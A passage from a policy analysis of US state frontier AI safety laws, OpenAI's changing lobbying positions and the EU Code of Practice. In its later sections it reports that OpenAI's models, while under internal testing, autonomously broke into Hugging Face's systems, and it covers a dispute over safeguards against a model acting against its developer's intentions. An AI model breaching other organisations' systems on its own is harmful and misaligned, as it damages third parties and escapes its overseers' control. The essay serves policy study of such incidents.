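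The bill stalled before any court considered this. According to the legislative record in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 without a recorded vote. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

### What the enacted laws recognise

California, New York and Illinois each included a narrower kind of deemed compliance in their frontier AI laws. The table compares these provisions with OpenAI's proposal and SB 3444.

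| | What the developer must do | Does the EU Code count? | What this satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter | Sign the Code or enter into a federal safety agreement | Yes | State requirements in general |
| SB 3444 (not enacted) | Produce a safety protocol, and either agree to be bound by the EU requirements or enter into a qualifying federal agreement | Yes | Conditions for the liability shield |
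| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Comply with a federal standard designated by the state | No | Incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | Comply with a federal standard designated by the state, which must also cover risk mitigation and audits | No | The corresponding state requirements |

Under the amended RAISE Act, developers can meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with federal laws, regulations or guidance that New York's regulator has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. They must send the state a copy of any federal report at the same time. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that this provision mirrors SB 53. Developers that use it would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports.

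The Illinois provision can cover more duties, but its conditions are harder to meet. It applies only if the federal rules match or exceed the state's on incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that declares its intention to rely on the federal rules is deemed compliant only to the extent that it meets them. This answers the objection that signing is not the same as complying, because a company that fell short on one point would again be subject to the state's own requirement on that point.

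A CAISI agreement would not qualify under any of the three laws, because it is a contract, not a law, regulation or guidance document. Guidance published by CAISI might qualify if a state designated it. The EU Code does not qualify because it is not federal. The laws give no reason for requiring a federal document, but there is a reasonable case for it. Voters in these states help elect the federal government, and Congress can override state law anyway.

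The Code can still influence how companies comply with state law. SB 315 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a company could base its Illinois framework on the one it wrote for the EU. This would save the company some work, and Illinois would keep its power to enforce its own law.

### OpenAI's change of position

By February 2026, OpenAI was praising the state laws. *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026) called the California and New York laws "landmark" legislation. In May, Lehane described the company's new strategy to Politico as "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported that the plan was to persuade large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard. OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 the week before, while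 SB 3444 was still in committee.

Nearly identical state laws avoid duplication because one set of documents can satisfy all of them. Each state can still enforce its own law, and none has to defer to the EU. OpenAI had thus moved from supporting the EU Code as a substitute for state law towards supporting harmonised state laws.

The company still kept part of its earlier argument. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By then the company also had less to fear from state law. Bordelon describes the laws it favoured as having little regulatory force and creating little new liability for catastrophic harm.

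In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July, and the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

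The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's request but found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". OpenAI backed the bill only after Newsom signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors. That risk depends on which companies the new duties would cover, since SB 53 already exempts smaller companies from its heavier requirements.

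OpenAI made the request on 21 August, and the legislature apparently had not made the changes when its session ended ten days later. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two related laws from the session, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of independent AI verifiers and auditors. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It objected that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, an argument close to the one in OpenAI's 2025 letter.

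In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said these should include prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model breaks during development. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, compared the company's demands to the EU's system.

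California also returned to the issue on 18 September, when Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later the state published recommendations that overlap with OpenAI's request but go well beyond it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing throughout training, wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns among them. These are still proposals, so a developer whose model repeated the July hack today would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

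## Does the European example support laws that regulate safety procedures?

The EU rules show that leading developers will accept legal duties to test their models, write safety frameworks and report incidents, but not yet that such duties prevent harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had been subject to these duties for almost a year when they disclosed, in July 2026, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Most Americans who argue over process-based laws don't rely on Europe as evidence. They defend or attack SB 53, and their arguments apply to the EU rules only where the two are similar.

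### The case for disclosure

Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis of the bill. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. The letter, as printed, doesn't mention the EU. Senator Wiener's office similarly described the bill in a press release as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law.

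If the leading companies already do what SB 53 requires, the law changes little at first, and its main value is in keeping them from weakening their safety practices later. It does this only in part, because a company can still weaken its framework. The law only makes such a change visible and leaves customers, journalists and legislators to react.

Supporters could also argue that a company already writing a framework for the EU's AI Office can write one for California at little extra cost. A Transformer reporter came close to making this argument in September 2025, noting that most leading developers other than Meta had already signed the EU Code. This was the reporter's observation, not a sponsor's. The argument is a good answer to complaints about cost, at least for companies that sell in Europe, but it has no bearing on whether the documents make models safer.

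The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Newsom commissioned, cites the EU on a narrower point. It recommends the AI Act's way of deciding which models to cover. Besides training compute, the Act lets the regulator consider a model's parameter count, training data size, cost, measured capabilities and number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to dangerous models that don't meet these criteria. In the passage that the committee quotes, the experts don't claim that European procedures have made any model safer.

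A more general argument for process-based law is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety standards. Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, make this argument in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should implement SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. On this view, a process-based law can succeed before it prevents any accidents, as long as it produces reliable evidence and someone uses it.

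### Paperwork and harm

Industry critics object that laws regulating safety procedures punish the wrong thing. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, quotes a policy analyst for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and complained that it lacked clear standards. The analyst was criticizing the California bill, not the EU rules.

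The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised a similar objection in a joint letter to legislators. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. They also argued that a company may not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The version of the letter that the committee printed doesn't cite the EU.

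Some of these points are weaker than they look. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The incident report is short, and the company can amend it later. The request for time to correct mistakes is more reasonable, since a company that publishes a report a week late probably hasn't endangered anyone.

The broader objection about paperwork is stronger for some failures than for others. A fire inspector can penalise a hotel for a locked emergency exit before anyone is hurt, and few people would call that a paperwork offence. A gap in the hotel's inspection log is less serious, although the log may be the only way to find out whether staff check the exits. SB 53 covers both a developer that ignores a safeguard it promised in its framework, which is like the locked exit, and one that omits a detail from a transparency report, which is like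 the gap in the log.

Waiting for tangible harm also makes little sense for catastrophic risks, because a fine after the event would come too late for the victims. The industry groups that complain about paperwork have not generally asked for liability instead. The Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 1047 the year before and, according to Transformer, was among the groups warning that the bill's liability provisions would stifle small companies.

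The trade groups asked for one change that would have brought SB 53 closer to the EU rules. They wanted it to cover risky models from developers of any size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The EU rules already do this, because they impose duties regardless of a developer's revenue.

In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, written for the Brussels think tank ECIPE after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue that the AI Act offers "very few lessons" to other jurisdictions. They say the EU needed a binding law because its member states might otherwise have passed conflicting ones, and because Europe's history of authoritarianism made limits on government use of AI more urgent. They also accuse EU planners of wanting to slow down foreign rivals. They argue that California had none of these reasons and that its existing laws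 already forbade most of the harms in question; building a nuclear bomb, for example, is illegal with or without help from ChatGPT.

Much of this concerns other parts of the AI Act, such as its ban on social scoring by governments. The paper predates the EU Code, and the main risks the Code covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, concern the United States as much as Europe. The point about conflicting laws also applies to the United States, but there it supports a federal law more than a Californian one. The argument from existing law also assumes a human offender, but prosecutors may have nobody to charge when a model breaks into a company's systems without being told to.

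### No minimum standard and no verification

Other critics think SB 53 requires too little. In a policy brief from late 2025, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the law allows a large company to publish a framework that amounts to doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce such a risk if it identified one in a model already on the market. ARI adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and no emergency powers if they don't.

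Wiener has accepted much of the first point. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, the senator said that a company with no safety policy can comply with SB 53 by disclosing that it has none. He expected few or no companies to do so, because of the public reaction. He also said that SB 53 became a transparency law because its predecessor, SB 1047, was a "liability law" that "didn't fly". California's choice of disclosure was therefore a political compromise as well as a judgement about what works.

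Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to ARI's. It scores SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment because the law requires "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. The vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles.

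Supporters of SB 53 cite the *California Report*'s comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, as a reason to require disclosure. ARI quotes the report's further argument that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent parties must verify what companies claim. Legislators required disclosure but dropped the audits that would have helped verify those claims.

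ARI's brief doesn't cite the EU, but the European rules address most of its complaints, at least on paper. The Code requires outside evaluators and a finding that risks are acceptable, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If the EU rules turn out to work, the parts that California left out may be the reason. In that case, a supporter of SB 53 couldn't cite Europe as proof that publication and incident reports are enough.

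### Bans on unreasonable risk

The main alternative in the state debates was to forbid companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done. If a violation of the bill led to death, injury or certain other harms, the developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

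New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act. According to ARI, the bill required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, so the state would have had a remedy against a company whose precautions were too weak. The amended act omits the ban. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it as close to SB 53, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reporting.

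Such a ban would cover a company that faithfully follows a useless framework, which is the case ARI worries about. It also leaves companies free to choose their own methods. But it is hard to decide what counts as unreasonable before anything has gone wrong. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano recount that eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 argued that the science of assessing AI risks was underdeveloped. If experts disagree about what a test result means, a developer can't be sure which models it may release, and a court will struggle to decide afterwards whether a release was lawful.

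Courts decide such questions about other new products, usually by comparing what a company did with what careful companies do. Transformer points out that the safety policies published under SB 53 could help judges and juries work out the industry standard or what counts as reasonable care. A process-based law can thus make a later outcome-based one easier to apply. An outcome-based rule, in turn, gives companies a reason to choose procedures that reduce risk, not just ones that are easy to document.

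The EU Code partly combines process-based and outcome-based rules, since its procedures include a condition on release. The European example therefore can't settle which kind works better.

### What the Illinois audits check

Illinois strengthened the process-based approach with SB 315, which requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028. METR explains that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required transparency reports. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer and receive a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

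The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, though it can impose security measures such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

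The annual audit answers the complaint that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments. An outsider with access to a company's records would look for broken commitments every year, so the company could no longer rely on its staff keeping quiet about them. The audit doesn't answer the complaint about standards because, as METR notes, the law never directs the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

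Suppose one developer promises ten rounds of testing and completes nine, while another promises one and completes it. The auditor might report a material deviation at the first developer and none at the second, even if the first developer's model is much safer. Developers that expect such audits have a reason to promise less. Illinois could have countered this with a minimum standard for frameworks or a ban like SB 1047's, but SB 315 remains a process-based law with better enforcement.

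### OpenAI's disputed release

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned this kind of promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such models, to prevent them from acting against their developer's intentions, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

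OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for long periods without human help. It had judged that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The allegation shows how SB 53 goes beyond the voluntary commitments. Before 2026, a company that departed from its framework risked only embarrassment. Now an outside group can compare the published framework with the release and call for a penalty. The missing item was substantive, since the disagreement was about whether a model that was good at hacking needed protection against misbehaviour.

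But the episode also supports ARI's criticism. OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, so it benefited from an unclear sentence and could remove the problem by rewriting that sentence. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. An Illinois auditor would at least have to say in writing whether the company had departed from its framework. Under the EU Code, OpenAI also has to justify to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, so an ambiguity in the framework would not settle the matter. However, the Commission could not yet have fined the company in February.

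### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident was a harder test because the victim was an outside company. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a significant security breach by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The models, which OpenAI was testing internally at the time, included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC7, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026).

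California law did not require OpenAI to report any of this, as the state concluded. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth, deception by a model, is narrowly defined.

The process-based approach is not solely to blame for the gap. According to the committee's analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns in September 2025 by narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". This moved the reporting rule towards tangible harm, as industry critics wanted, and the rule then did not cover a serious warning in which nobody was hurt. Incident reporting is most useful for such warnings, because they come while there is still time to act.

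The laws in New York and Illinois might have done no better. Both require reports within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, but METR describes them as otherwise quite similar, and a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't have to be reported.

A ban on releasing dangerous models would also not have covered the break-in, because it happened during a test. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047. That bill might have helped, but mainly through its procedural parts, which required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut a model down in place before training began.

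The EU Code probably covered the July incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a technology company doesn't fit easily into this list, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under EU law. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office.

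They also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. It is disputed whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a different security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

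The EU rules did better than SB 53 at bringing the July incident to a regulator. They also allowed the regulator to follow up, whereas California had no comparable duty to enforce. According to Bot Mutiny, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

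The same rules did not stop OpenAI's models from hacking another company, even though OpenAI had signed the Code, whose duties cover development as well as release. Defenders of the EU can fairly reply that the Commission could not fine anyone until August, and that nobody can count the incidents the Code may have prevented. Still, Americans who cite Europe as proof that process-based rules keep people safe have to account for the break-in.

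Arnold and Llerena draw the narrower lesson that governments need better rules on sharing information about such incidents. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, called on 3 August for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents, The Next Web reported. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI, the company responsible, asked California for stronger rules. Both were asking for more process-based regulation.

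### California's record so far

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and value it for the evidence it will generate. They want California to build capacity for independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI disputes of February and July also point to weaknesses in both areas. Some of the Carnegie group have a stake in the approach, since Singer helped write the *California Report* and his colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of its three leaders, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise. They say SB 53 lets government bodies verify companies' claims, but the legislature removed the audits that would have done most of the verifying.

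The public can't yet check how much evidence the law has produced. Incident reports to the state and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers.
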